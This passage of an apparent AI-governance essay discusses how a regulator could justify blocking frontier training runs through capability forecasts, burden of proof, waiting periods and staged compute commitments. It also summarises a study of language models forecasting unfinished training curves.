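To block a training run because the model is predicted to cross a capability threshold, the agency would need a forecast it could defend. It would have to see results from small models trained with the planned recipe, the compute planned for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the amount of elicitation the forecast assumes. To turn a predicted score into a probability, it would also need a record of the company's earlier forecasts that shows whether each was too high or too low. A company that wants to start training has an incentive to forecast low,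 so somebody else should hold dated copies of its forecasts. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside companies, with roughly the access of an employee, could hold them.

The law would also have to say who must prove what. The forecast of 40%, with a typical error of 16 points, gives a 27% chance of crossing the threshold. The agency would block the run if the company had to show that the chance is below 5%, but the run would go ahead if the agency had to show that it is above 50%. To get below 5% with a forecast of 40%, the company would need a typical error of about 6 points. The error in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest was larger than that, and their errors on real results were larger still.

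The agency may find it more practical to block a run because of inadequate safeguards. If the current model is near a threshold and the company's security isn't ready for a stronger model, the agency needs only a rough forecast that the next model will be more capable, and inspectors can check the security directly.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period between training a much stronger model and using it to improve later ones. According to Parekh, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, and Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. The wait gives the company time to measure the model's abilities instead of predicting them. Two weeks are enough for automated benchmarks but not for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's. The waiting period also does not address the risks of training the model.

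### Committing the compute in stages

A company can approve a training run in stages. For example, it can approve the first fifth of the compute, test the model, revise the forecast and then decide about the rest.

Suppose the company forecasts a score of 40% before training, with a typical error of 16 points. A fifth of the way through the run, it makes a new estimate from the early results, with a typical error of 8 points. If the errors are independent, the company should weight each estimate by one over its squared error, which gives the new estimate four times the weight of the old one.

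| Estimate from early results | Combined forecast | Typical error | Chance of reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 40% | 16 points | 27% |
| 34% | 35.2% | 7.2 points | 2% |
| 52% | 49.6% | 7.2 points | 48% |

At the cost ratio of five, the company would have started preparing before the run. The lower result would let it scale back the preparations, and the higher one would be a reason to speed them up or to stop the run with 80% of the compute unused.

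The errors may not be independent, however. If both estimates ignore the same gain from reinforcement learning, both will be too low, and combining them won't correct the error. If both are 10 points too low, the 2% in the table becomes 25%.

An early version of the model also looks weaker than it should, because its learning rate is still high and it has had no post-training. The company can reduce this problem by copying the model, lowering the copy's learning rate, giving the copy a short round of post-training and then testing it. This takes extra compute, but far less than finishing a run that the company would rather have stopped.

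Evaluators can also reserve the expensive tests for the versions that need them. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough sequence that starts by comparing a model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, evaluators check whether it has the particular skills whose absence now limits attackers. If it does, they simulate a large part of an attack. In a staged run, they could make the first comparison at every checkpoint and run the simulation only after an alarm.

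### Language models as forecasters of unfinished runs

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models make this kind of mid-run forecast. They collected 682 public training runs: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 of mixed types from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A forecaster saw the first 20% of a run's curve, along with its settings, description and code, and predicted the rest.

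The curves showed training loss or reward (the score a model earns during reinforcement learning). None showed a dangerous-capability result, so a company would still have to use the predicted loss or reward to forecast a score on a hacking or biology test.

Zhao and colleagues measured each forecast's skill against the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the curve stays at its last observed value. A skill of 0 means the forecast is no better than that assumption, and 1 means it is perfect. If the simple forecast of the loss is off by 0.20 on average and a better one is off by 0.07, the better one has a skill of 0.65.

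| Forecaster | Pretraining and fine-tuning loss | Reinforcement learning | Hugging Face runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Best curve-fitting program | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, the language models were barely better than a program given no information about the experiment. They had a clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where rewards are noisy, but even the best of them removed less than half the error of a forecast that assumes no change. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than that forecast, with a skill of −0.15.

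These results fit earlier evidence that reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than loss. If a company commits its compute in stages, its early revision should therefore reduce uncertainty about pretraining more than uncertainty about the training that follows.

Zhao and colleagues cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%, in a test on 125 questions, by giving it the complete curves of three similar past runs. Letting the models work as agents, with files, Python and a search tool, cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and made little difference to accuracy. A frontier company has a private archive of its own runs, so it could probably forecast better than these public results suggest, at least while it keeps to familiar training recipes.

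The models could also predict the effect of a change that hadn't happened yet. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models with 124 million parameters. In half of them, they froze part of the network after the first 20% of training. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the run that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the time was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would add 0.098 to the loss, and it added 0.116. Such predictions matter for staged decisions because companies often change the data or settings partway through a run, and a curve fitted to the early part can't account for that.

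The forecasts were good enough to save compute when choosing between pretraining runs. In a replay of ten sets of runs from two projects, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run per set to continue. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best final loss was within 1% of the spread within the set. Getting the same result took 33.5% less compute in one project and 42.6% less in the other than it would have by keeping the runs that were ahead at the time. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, the model's choices were no better than keeping the runs that were ahead.

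Warnings of trouble were much less reliable. Zhao and colleagues tested monitoring methods on 100 runs that eventually failed and 200 similar healthy ones, allowing each method one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best general method caught 41% of the failures, which means missing about 59 failing runs and wrongly stopping about 40 healthy ones.
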